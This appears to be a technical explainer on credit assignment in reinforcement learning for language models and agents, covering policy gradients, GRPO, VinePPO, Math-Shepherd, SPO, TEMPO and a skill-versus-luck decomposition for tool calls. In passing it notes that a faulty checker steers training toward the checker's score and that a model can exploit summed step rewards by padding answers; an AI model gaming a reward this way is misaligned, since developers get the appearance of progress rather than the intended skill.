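# Credit assignment in reinforcement learning for language models: its assumptions and how they fail for agents

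## How a final reward becomes an update to each token

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Language model developers use it after initial training on text, mostly to improve models at mathematics, programming and using software tools. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and one attempt at a hard problem can take thousands of them. The attempt is usually scored only once, at the end, for example by checking whether the answer is right or the program passes its tests. Credit assignment is the problem of dividing responsibility for that score among the tokens.

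The credit assignment problem is older than language models. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as the challenge of linking actions to their long-term consequences. In most real decision problems, feedback is noisy and late, so it is hard to tell whether a good outcome came from a good decision or from luck. Training on single written answers avoids much of this difficulty because the model only writes between the first token and the last. It returns when developers train agents, models that call tools, read the replies and act again over many turns.

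### A language model as a policy

A policy, in reinforcement learning, is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. A language model already fits that description. Given a prompt *x*, it writes an answer *y* one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

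Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written.

Training a policy requires a decision process, which defines the states, the actions, how an action leads from one state to the next, and when the reward is given. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng et al., 2025) describes two versions that are common for language models. In the token-level process, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Each transition appends that token to the state, so it is deterministic. In the response-level process, the state is the prompt alone, the action is the whole answer, and the episode (one complete attempt, from prompt to reward) ends after one step.

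When the only reward is for the finished answer, the two versions lead to the same basic update. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so raising the answer's log-probability with some weight is the same as raising each token's log-probability with that weight. Training therefore gives every token equal credit by default, and assigning credit more finely requires extra information.

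### Turns, tool replies and hidden state

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent's episode as one decision process nested inside another. In the outer process, each action is a full message from the model, and the state is the history of the interaction so far. In the inner process, each action is a single token of that message. For example, when a shopping agent issues the command "search[queen-sized bed, black]", the command is one action in the outer process and a sequence of actions in the inner one. The shop's search engine then returns a page of results, which is added to the history, and the next turn begins. A natural reward is 1 if the agent can buy the right item at the end and 0 otherwise.

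Within a turn, appending a token still has one known result, but the environment's response between turns can vary. The search engine may rank products differently from one day to the next, a request may time out, and a human user may answer in many ways. The history is also only a partial record of the environment's state. The shop has stock levels and session data that never appear on the page, and a coding agent works among files it has not opened. This hidden state matters most when a trainer wants to restart an episode from the middle.

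### Why the environment's probabilities drop out

One might expect randomness and hidden state to undermine the training method itself, but they do not. The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let *s* be the full state of the situation, hidden parts included, and let *h* be the text that the model can see. The probability of an episode τ is a product of the model's choices and the environment's responses:

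$$P_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The trainer wants to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$, where *R*(τ) is the final reward. The gradient of *J* is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest. Since the derivative of log *P* is the derivative of *P* divided by *P*, one can write

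$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum with three kinds of term: the starting state, the model's choices and the environment's responses. Only the model's choices contain θ. As OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its Spinning Up teaching course, puts the step, the environment has no dependence on the parameters, so the gradients of its terms are zero. What remains is

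$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

In the simplest form of policy gradient, the trainer runs a number of episodes, multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the episode's reward, and averages the results. The approach goes back to work such as Sutton, McAllester and colleagues' *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, which represented the policy explicitly instead of deriving it from estimates of value.

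The derivation also holds when transitions are random. For a single written answer, every transition has probability 1, so its log-probability is zero and there is no environment term. For an agent, these terms can be nonzero, but their gradients are still zero because they don't depend on θ. The derivation also covers episodes with several turns. The sum includes every token the model chose, in any turn, and leaves out the text of tool replies because the environment chose it. If a tool is itself a copy of the model being trained, however, its replies do depend on θ, and the trainer must either count them as actions or accept that the gradient ignores part of θ's effect.

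The theorem does need the actions to come from the policy that the trainer is updating. Real systems often don't strictly meet this condition, because they sample a large batch with one version of the model and then take several update steps on that batch. The usual remedy is to multiply each token's term by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, but this can cause other problems. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on a mathematics dataset with several popular algorithms, and training collapsed partway through with almost all of the standard ones. They traced the collapse to extreme values of this ratio. Variants that kept the ratio out of the loss avoided this collapse, although some of them drifted into trivially short outputs. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset, but it shows that the sampling condition matters in practice.

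The other requirement is that the expected reward must be what the trainer wants to maximize. The derivation holds for any *R*, so if a faulty checker or a biased judge supplies the reward, the gradient points accurately toward a higher score from that checker or judge.

### Baselines, values and critics

The policy gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy in any one batch. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, from the same course, proves that an action should get no credit for rewards that arrived before it, because those terms average to zero and only add noise. Removing them helps in games that award points throughout, but makes no difference when the only reward arrives after the last token, because no token has an earlier reward to remove.

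A baseline does more. It is a reference reward *b* that the trainer subtracts from the observed one, so that an attempt gets credit for doing better than expected and blame for doing worse. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as *b* does not depend on the action in question. The probabilities of all possible actions sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = 0$$

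The natural choice for *b* is the value *V*(*s*), the expected final reward from a given state under the current policy. *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the expected reward after taking action *a* in that state and following the policy from then on. The advantage is the difference, *A*(*s*,*a*) = *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *V*(*s*). Knowing the true advantage of every token would solve the credit assignment problem. For example, if a model that has written half a proof finishes it correctly 40% of the time, but 70% of the time when its next line is a particular substitution, the advantage of that line is +0.3.

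In practice advantages must be estimated, and one way is with a critic, a learned model that predicts value. Zhou and colleagues train a turn-level critic, with one network for *Q* and another for *V*, on data from all previous interactions. The estimated advantage of a message then serves as the reward for every token in it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the most widely used alternative to critics, gives two reasons why critics for individual tokens are harder to build. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it requires substantial extra memory and computation. Also, usually only the last token receives a score, which makes it difficult to train a critic that is accurate at each earlier token.

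### One group of eight attempts

The alternative is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It has no critic. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. Write $\bar r$ for the mean of the group's rewards and σ for their standard deviation. An attempt *i* with reward $r_i$ then gives each of its tokens the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

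This number then enters an objective that the trainer maximizes. Each token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A_i,\ \tilde\rho\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

and the objective is the mean of these contributions, taken first over the tokens of each attempt, then over the *G* attempts in the group, and finally over prompts. The symbol ρ is the token's ratio of new to old probability from above. Its clipped version $\tilde\rho$ is the same ratio held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the clip removes the incentive to push the ratio far beyond 1 in the direction the advantage favors. The last term, with a weight β that the trainer sets, is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. In the original experiments the trainers sampled 64 answers per question and took one update step per batch, so the ratio was 1 at the moment of the update and the clip had nothing to do.

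If two of eight attempts at the same problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the group's mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives every token of a correct attempt +0.75 and every token of a wrong attempt −0.25, before any scaling. Counting each attempt once, these values sum to zero across the group.

| Advantage of each token | In the 2 correct attempts | In the 6 wrong attempts |
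|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Reward minus mean of the other seven | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| Reward minus group mean, divided by standard deviation | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The group mean includes the attempt's own reward, so the baseline does depend on the action. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this is harmless. Subtracting the group mean gives exactly (*G* − 1)/*G* times the result of subtracting the mean of the other attempts, which does not depend on the action. Here the factor is 7/8, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

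Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. For right-or-wrong rewards with *k* correct attempts, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, about 0.43 in the example. Bay and Yearick prove that with the division, the update for one prompt equals this number times the difference between the average gradient of the correct attempts and that of the wrong ones. Without the division, the multiplier is the square, about 0.19. As groups grow large, the version with the division maximizes 2 arcsin √*p* instead of the success rate *p*, which gives very hard and very easy prompts extra weight. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, they calculate that the division raises the share of the gradient from prompts at the extremes of difficulty from 13.9% to 24.7%. The paper is a preprint, and its training experiment used simulated prompts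 with a simple success probability in place of a language model, but anyone can check the central algebra by hand. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

When all eight attempts at a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time will fail all eight attempts in about one group in ten. Bay and Yearick put the share of groups with identical rewards at 44% across Big-Math, for groups of eight. Another variant, DAPO, discards these groups and samples more.

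Tokens with the same advantage can still have different weights in the update. The original objective averages over the tokens of each attempt before it averages over attempts, so each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 200. Liu and colleagues mention the resulting bias toward longer incorrect responses, which the Dr. GRPO developers had identified. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most training libraries now average over all the tokens in the group at once, which removes this difference in weight.

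Equal credit within an attempt is still crude, because it also reinforces or discourages tokens that have no effect on success. Suppose four attempts in the group of eight open with the word "First" and four with "Let", and the choice has no bearing on success. Leaving the length weights aside, the net push on "First" is the sum of the advantages of the attempts that used it. If one correct and three wrong attempts did, the sum is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, as it should be. If both correct attempts did, the sum is 1.5 − 0.5 = +1, and training makes a meaningless habit more likely. If neither did, the sum is −1. Of the 70 equally likely ways to distribute the openings, 30 produce one of these two errors. The errors cancel over many groups, which is all that the theorem guarantees, but each irrelevant token in each attempt adds such noise, so training needs more samples.

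Giving every token the same number is a bigger problem for agents. The formula doesn't change. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies it to mathematical reasoning with tools, using a rule-based checker to supply the reward. But if an agent makes nine sensible tool calls and then fails because a server timed out, every token it wrote receives the same negative number, including those in the nine sensible calls.

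### Three assumptions and their revision

Much of the research since GRPO has tried to improve on giving every token equal credit, and most of the early methods were developed on single written answers. According to a survey of this work, a single-author preprint from April 2026, all the methods for reasoning rely on three assumptions. The first is that transitions are deterministic, so appending a token has one known result. The second is that the trajectory is a single generation, with no outside reply in the middle. The third is that the outcome is verifiable, so a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

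The version of the survey current in August 2026 states the conditions more carefully. It replaces deterministic transitions with the condition that the recorded text and the model's generation settings together are a sufficient state for whatever continuation the trainer wants to estimate. It replaces the single generation with the ability to branch, which means the trainer can start new continuations from a controlled point and measure how faithfully the restart reproduces it. The outcome must be checkable under a verifier that the researchers declare. The survey has also dropped its claim about all reasoning methods; it now says that many of them benefit from these conditions, and that none of the conditions follows merely from working with text.

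Both lists come from one author and don't represent a consensus in the field, but GRPO shows why the revision is more accurate. GRPO compares complete attempts at the same prompt and never restarts one from the middle, so it doesn't need branching. The policy gradient it relies on remains valid when tools behave randomly and episodes have many turns. The claim that every method for reasoning depends on determinism was therefore too strong. The methods that do depend on something like determinism try to identify which step in an attempt mattered, for instance by comparing the expected reward before and after the step.

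The assumptions seem to serve two purposes. Deterministic transitions and single-generation trajectories mostly make credit assignment efficient, precise and fine-grained. Without them, a trainer needs more samples, better estimators or more engineering, but can still be optimizing for the intended goal. A verifiable outcome also improves efficiency, since a program can easily score thousands of attempts. But it also determines whether the goal is the intended one, because a policy gradient computed from the wrong reward will, with enough samples, quite reliably produce the wrong behavior.

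## How deterministic text makes step-level credit cheap

The advantage of a step is *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *V*(*s*). When the only reward comes at the end, *Q* is itself an average of values, taken over every state that could come next:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

For written text this sum has one term. Appending the step *a* to the text *s* always produces the same longer text, written *sa* here, so *Q*(*s*,*a*) = *V*(*sa*) and

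$$A(s,a)=V(sa)-V(s)$$

The step can be a token, a line or a whole paragraph, so a trainer who can estimate the value at two points in an answer can also estimate the credit for the text between them. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to assign credit in mathematical solutions and notes that it depends on the environment being deterministic.

### A solution with one mistake

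The credits along an answer add up to a familiar quantity. Let $s_0$ be the prompt and $s_n$ the complete answer, whose value is simply its reward *R*. Every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1})\big]=R-V(s_0)$$

The right-hand side is the whole-answer credit, which GRPO estimates by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward. Step-level credit divides this amount among the steps, whereas GRPO gives each step the full amount.

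Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time. In one attempt, its first step sets up the problem neatly and raises the chance of success to 45%. The second step contains an arithmetic mistake, and the chance falls to 10%. The third step corrects the mistake and raises the chance to 70%, and the fourth reaches the right answer.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Step credit | Reward minus value before | Whole-answer credit |
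|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Setup | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| 2. Mistake | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.35 | +0.55 | +0.60 |
| 3. Correction | 0.10 | 0.70 | +0.60 | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| 4. Finish | 0.70 | 1 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.60 |

The step credits sum to 0.60. Whole-answer credit gives 0.60 to every step, so in this attempt it reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correction.

Both kinds of credit are still right on average. For the second step, the whole-answer credit of 0.60 is the sum of +0.05 from the step before it, −0.35 from the step itself, and +0.90 from the steps after it. The contribution from the earlier step doesn't depend on the second step's content, so it acts as a baseline and drops out of the average gradient. The contribution from later steps averages to zero over all the ways the model might finish from that point. Most attempts that contain the mistake will fail,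 so with enough attempts GRPO discourages it too. Step-level credit removes the noise from the other steps, so training should need fewer attempts.

### Finishing the answer several times

The identity helps only if the trainer knows the values. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm whose clipped objective GRPO shares, estimates them with a critic. It usually turns the critic's predictions into credit with generalized advantage estimation, which takes a step's own value difference and adds the differences of later steps, weighted by λ, λ² and so on. At λ = 0, only the step's own difference remains. At λ = 1, the sum equals the final reward minus the value before the step, so even a perfect critic would give the mistake in the example a credit of +0.55.

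Real critics are far from perfect. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked critics' predictions against reference values computed by finishing each partial solution 256 times. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, the share of predictions within 0.05 of the reference started low for a 7-billion-parameter model and climbed to 65%. When the critic had to pick the best of five sampled next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. The critics still explained 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes, which by the usual measure meant they were well trained. But a critic can do well on that measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't tell a good step from a bad one in the same solution.

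Their alternative, VinePPO, replaces the critic with continuation estimates. The model first writes its training answers as usual, and the trainer divides each one into reasoning steps. At the start of each step, the trainer gives the model the prompt and the answer so far as a new prompt, which restores the state apart from small numerical differences. The model then finishes the answer *K* times, and a program checks the results. With $\eta_k$ for the *k*-th continuation, the estimates are

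$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),\qquad \hat A(s_t,a_t)=r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward received at that step, which is zero until the end, and γ is the discount on later rewards, which VinePPO sets to 1. After the last step no reward remains, so the next value is zero and the formula gives *R* minus the value before the step. Every token in a step gets the step's advantage, and the trainer discards the continuations. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, the survey that is the source of the three assumptions, gives VinePPO's advantage as the final reward minus the value before the step. That is the λ = 1 formula, which removes noise from earlier steps but keeps noise from later ones.

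VinePPO generates a lot of extra text. A MATH solution has about eight steps on average, so the default of nine continuations per step means 72 for each training answer. Continuations from later steps are shorter, so if the steps are equally long, the 72 together are about as long as 40 complete answers. Fast generation software makes this practical, but each training iteration still took up to twice as long as with PPO for the 7-billion-parameter model, and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

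The extra time was worthwhile in these experiments, because VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds of the time with the larger one. It also ended with higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO on both mathematics datasets. The models in these 2024 experiments are now outdated, but the comparison with PPO was unusually clean because both runs used settings tuned for PPO and differed only in how they estimated values.

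### The sampling error of nine continuations

Each continuation either succeeds or fails, so an average of *K* continuations from a state with value *V* has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{K}}$$

For *V* = 0.45 and *K* = 9, the standard error is 0.17. A step's estimated credit is the difference between two such averages, so the estimate of the first step's true credit, +0.05, has a standard error of about 0.23 and will have the wrong sign roughly one time in three. A trainer would need nearly 800 continuations at each end of the step to separate a credit this small from zero by two standard errors. Nine continuations are more useful for bigger changes. The mistake's credit of −0.35 is almost two standard errors from zero, and the correction's credit of +0.60 is more than three.

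An error in one estimate also affects the credit given to the steps on either side of it. If the estimate after the first step is 0.1 too high, the first step gets 0.1 too much credit and the second gets 0.1 too little.

Training works despite these errors because they aren't systematic. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that the average gradient is correct for any number of continuations, even one. Whole-answer credit is also noisy, since after the first step of the example the final reward will be either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.50. That is more than twice the error of the nine-continuation estimate. But with a single continuation at each point, the error of the step credit rises to 0.70, and at values like these it takes about two continuations to match whole-answer credit. When Kazemnejad and colleagues tried one, three and nine continuations, accuracy improved with each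 increase, and training with nine also progressed fastest in real time, even though each iteration took longer.

Most states are easier to estimate than one with a value of 0.45, because the standard error shrinks to zero as the value approaches 0 or 1. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the reference 70% to 90% of the time. An estimate from nine continuations is always a multiple of one ninth, so it rarely lands that close to a middling value. Most of the tested states must therefore have had values near 0 or 1. This fits another VinePPO result, that most steps changed the chance of success little or not at all. If only a few steps matter, many of the continuations are wasted, and several other methods try to use fewer.

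### Training a model on the estimates

One option is to generate continuations once, before reinforcement learning starts, and use them to train another model to predict the results of new continuations. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to build a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Earlier process reward models learned from human judgments of individual steps, which are expensive to collect.

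The algorithm starts with a large set of sampled solutions to problems with known answers. A separate model then finishes each solution eight times from the end of every step. The soft label for a step is the fraction of these completions that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. The process reward model learns to predict the labels, and during reinforcement learning it provides a reward after every step. The dataset had about 270,000 solutions for MATH alone. If each had eight steps, labeling them would take about 15 million completions, but the trained model can score a new solution without generating any.

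In PPO training of Mistral-7B, step rewards raised accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while a reward model that scored only complete solutions raised it to 31.3%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% with step rewards and to 81.8% with rewards for complete solutions only. On both benchmarks, most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself and a smaller part from step-level credit. Mistral-7B is a 2023 model, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

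Hard labels are more likely to mark a mistake as good when there are more completions. In the example, the model still succeeds 10% of the time after the mistake, so the chance that at least one completion succeeds, and the mistake gets labeled as good, is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% with four completions and 57% with eight. When Wang and colleagues labeled 160 steps by hand, the hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time with four completions, and less often with more. Soft labels improved with more completions, but the researchers trained on hard labels because they were simpler to implement, and found no substantial difference between the two in how well the resulting models picked out correct solutions.

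A more basic problem is that both labels estimate value rather than the change in value. If a trainer gives the soft label as a reward after each step, the four steps receive 0.45, 0.10, 0.70 and 1. A pointless line added after the correction would receive another 0.70, whereas a reward based on the change in value would be zero. A model can exploit this by writing more steps, which is one reason some later designs use the lowest step score instead of the sum. The labels also describe what the completer could do from each point, but the model in training may become better or worse at finishing the same solution.

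### Fewer and better-placed boundaries

*Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps VinePPO's continuation estimates but places them more carefully. If the model gave every token in a stretch of text a probability near 1, the value can hardly change there, since almost every continuation would have contained the same tokens. SPO-chain, the version for short answers, therefore starts a new segment after every five tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.9. At each boundary the model finishes the answer nine times, and a segment's credit is the difference between the values at its two ends. In one example, the model multiplied $300 by 600 instead of 24, and the first digit of 600 was one of these low-probability tokens.

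SPO-chain also updates only the uncertain tokens and leaves out the rest. On GSM8K, with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the researchers tested this token mask separately:

| Accuracy on GSM8K | All tokens | Uncertain tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO-chain | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Segment-level credit alone added about nine points to GRPO, and the mask alone added about eight. Together they added eleven, so their benefits overlap heavily, probably because both keep training from reinforcing or penalizing tokens that had no effect on the outcome. The mask is the obvious method to try first because it needs no continuations, though its benefit may not carry over to other models.

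Very fine-grained credit helped little in the same experiments. Placing a boundary after every two uncertain tokens gave slightly better results than placing one after every five, while placing one after every hundred gave much worse results.

### Reusing the continuations

VinePPO and SPO-chain use their continuations only for estimation, then discard them. This takes too much compute for long answers, so Guo and colleagues also developed SPO-tree, which trains on all of its continuations. For each question, the model writes six openings of a fixed length, six continuations of each opening, and six endings for each continuation, which gives 216 complete answers. If the three segments of each answer are equally long, the tree contains 258 segments, while 216 separate answers would contain 648.

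The value of a complete answer is its reward, and the value of any earlier point is the average value of its six branches. A segment's credit is its value minus the average value of the segments that start from the same point. That average is the estimated value of the starting point, so this is the value-difference identity again. When the tree has only one layer, the method is the same as GRPO.

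On 500 problems from MATH, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with SPO-tree did much better than one trained with GRPO when answers had to be short. Accuracy was 73.6% against 62.0% with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, and 82.8% against 75.2% with about 4,000. With about 32,000 tokens, the two models were nearly equal, at 84.8% and 84.0%. SPO-tree apparently taught the model to reach answers in fewer words, with little effect on which problems it could eventually solve. The GRPO run lacked the token mask, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the tree.

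Trees also introduce a weighting problem. In ordinary training, each answer contributes one opening and one ending. A 6-6-6 tree has six openings and 216 endings, so counting every segment once gives endings much more weight. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) derives weights that recover the single-answer objective. The tokens need no off-policy correction, because the current policy sampled all of them.

Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, avoid extra generations altogether. Their method, TEMPO, takes the answers in an ordinary GRPO group and merges them wherever they begin with the same tokens. The value of a shared opening is the average reward of the answers that begin with it. Each token's advantage is then GRPO's credit plus a correction:

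$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{(r_i-\bar r)+\big(V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big)}{\sigma}$$

The correction at a token is zero unless the sampled answers diverge there. Once an answer has separated from all the others, the value of every later prefix is that answer's own reward, so the rest of its tokens get plain GRPO credit. Sampled answers often diverge early, so the correction changes little of the credit in the middle of a long solution.

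TEMPO also learns only from the outcomes GRPO already has. When both correct attempts in the earlier group of eight happen to be among the four that open with "First", GRPO's net push on that irrelevant word is +1. TEMPO estimates the value at 0.25 for the prompt and 0.5 after "First", so it adds 0.25 in each of those four attempts, which doubles the accidental push to +2. The correction is more informative at later branching points because it compares an answer only with others that share its opening, but it is still based on a handful of attempts.

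The reported results are nevertheless good. On MATH, TEMPO reached 87.0% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, against 82.4% for GRPO, and 91.0% against 87.6% with a 4-billion one. With the larger model, it reached GRPO's best accuracy about 1.4 times faster. There are reasons for caution, though. When Tran and colleagues varied the number of attempts per prompt with the smaller model, TEMPO's lead over GRPO was only about 0.5 to 2 points. Their PPO baseline used λ = 1, so its credit was the reward minus the value before each token, and TEMPO's lead over it is weak evidence about how TEMPO compares with critics that use value differences. They also tested a version of GRPO that updates only the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain. On MATH, it did slightly worse than plain GRPO with the smaller model and slightly better with the larger one, whereas Guo and colleagues found an eight-point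 gain with a similar mask.

### Dividing the reward without estimating values

A training method can give each token its own reward without estimating any values. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using a learned reward model that scores complete answers. This model computes attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to its internal summary of the text. The researchers gave each token a share of the final reward in proportion to its weight, which took almost no extra computation, and reported faster and more stable training.

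The shares always add up to the final reward, so the best policy stays the same. They can be written as differences Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) of a quantity Φ that accumulates along the answer, just as step credits are differences of *V*. But the reward can still be divided wrongly. In the example, all four attention shares would be positive, because attention weights are never negative, so the mistake would receive part of the reward. The scores implicit in a preference-trained model also provide token-level credit without continuations.

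### What each estimator needs

Whole-answer GRPO needs only a final score, while the finer estimators rely on properties of written text. In the table, "yes" under "deterministic next state" means that a step's credit is exact only if nothing random happens between the two points where the trainer measures value. The extra generations listed are those used in the published experiments.

| Estimator | Deterministic next state | Ability to branch | Checkable final answer | Checkable steps | Extra generations |
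|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer GRPO | No | No | Any final score will do | No | None |
| PPO with a critic | Only when λ is below 1 | No | Any final score will do | No | None, but a second model to train |
| TEMPO | Yes | No, but answers must share openings | Yes | No | None |
| VinePPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Nine per step |
| SPO-chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Nine per segment |
| SPO-tree | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None discarded, but 216 answers per question |
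| Math-Shepherd | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Eight per step, before training |
| Human step labels | No | No | No | Yes | None |

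## Separating good decisions from luck when tools are unpredictable

Step-level credit for a written answer is the change in value between two points in the text. If the step is a tool call, the tool's reply arrives before the second point and may depend on chance, so the change in value reflects both the quality of the agent's decision and the luck of the reply.

An agent's results depend partly on chance because of timeouts, changing web pages and unpredictable users. Rate limits and race conditions also add chance. Under a rate limit, a server may reject a request because the agent has sent too many in a short period. In a race condition, two programs write to the same file at the same time, and the result may depend on which one finishes first.

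These events happen by chance, but an agent can respond to them well or badly. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, simulated a company's back office in which tool calls fail at random. After a brief failure, the agent can try again. After a rate limit it has to wait, and during an outage the same request fails for the rest of the episode. Other calls return out-of-date records or only part of a list. The simulator can also carry out a request and then report a timeout, so an agent that retries without checking may repeat an action that has already succeeded.

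### Skill and luck terms

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) separates good decisions from luck by treating the environment as a second, imaginary agent called nature. The agent chooses an action, nature chooses what happens next, and each choice has its own advantage.

Their result concerns the return *G*, which is the total reward of an episode after discounting. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81. With γ = 1, as in VinePPO, delay doesn't matter. The return then splits into three parts:

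$$G=V(s_0)+\sum_t\gamma^t A(s_t,a_t)+\sum_t\gamma^t B_t$$

$$B_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t)$$

The starting value *V*(*s*₀) is the policy's average return from this prompt. The advantages measure how much the agent's choices changed the expected return, and the luck terms *B* measure how much the environment's replies changed it.

To prove this, we add *A* and *B* for the same step, which cancels *Q* and leaves the value difference $r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. In the discounted sum of these differences, the intermediate values cancel as they do for written text, so the total is *G* − *V*(*s*₀). Each luck term averages to zero for any given action because *Q* is by definition the average of $r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ over the possible replies. For written text there is only one possible reply, so every luck term is exactly zero.

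Agents rarely see the full state of their environment. In *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Pan and Schölkopf replace the state with the history of what the agent has observed, and the same decomposition holds. The luck terms then include hidden facts as well as random events. If a product went out of stock before the episode began, nothing random happens when the agent searches for it. But the agent could not have known the product was unavailable, so the drop in value when it finds out counts as bad luck.

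### A choice between two tools

Suppose an agent can call one of two tools and currently picks each half the time. Tool A works 90% of the time and tool B works 50% of the time. The agent completes the task 80% of the time if the call works and 20% of the time if it fails.

The value of choosing tool A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For tool B it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. The value before the choice is the average of the two, 0.62, so the true advantages are +0.12 for A and −0.12 for B.

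A trainer who uses value differences subtracts 0.62 from the value after the tool's reply. That value is 0.8 if the tool worked and 0.2 if it failed, whichever tool the agent called, so both tools get +0.18 when they work and −0.42 when they fail.

| Event | Share of calls | Value difference | True advantage | Luck term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A works | 45% | +0.18 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| A fails | 5% | −0.42 | +0.12 | −0.54 |
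| B works | 25% | +0.18 | −0.12 | +0.30 |
| B fails | 25% | −0.42 | −0.12 | −0.30 |

The credit is right on average. Tool A's average credit is 0.9 × 0.18 − 0.1 × 0.42 = +0.12, and the same calculation for tool B gives −0.12. But the credit for a single call has the wrong sign whenever A fails or B works, which is 30% of calls.

Whole-episode credit is even noisier than value differences. If the trainer subtracts 0.62 from the final reward, the tool choice gets credit of the wrong sign in 38% of episodes. The average whole-episode credit would need about 53 calls to tool A to reach two standard errors above zero, compared with 9 calls for value differences. Accurate values before and after a call are therefore very useful even when tools are unpredictable.

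So many samples are necessary because the choice of tool has only a small effect on the result. The terms of the decomposition are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the final reward. Here the choice of tool contributes 6% of that variance, luck in the reply contributes 26%, and whatever happens after the call contributes the remaining 68%.

One way to remove the luck of the tool's reply is to predict *Q* before the reply arrives. A critic given the history and the chosen tool, but not the reply, should learn from many past episodes to predict 0.74 and 0.50. The turn-level critic of Zhou and colleagues estimates *Q* this way, so its advantages exclude this luck as far as its networks are accurate.

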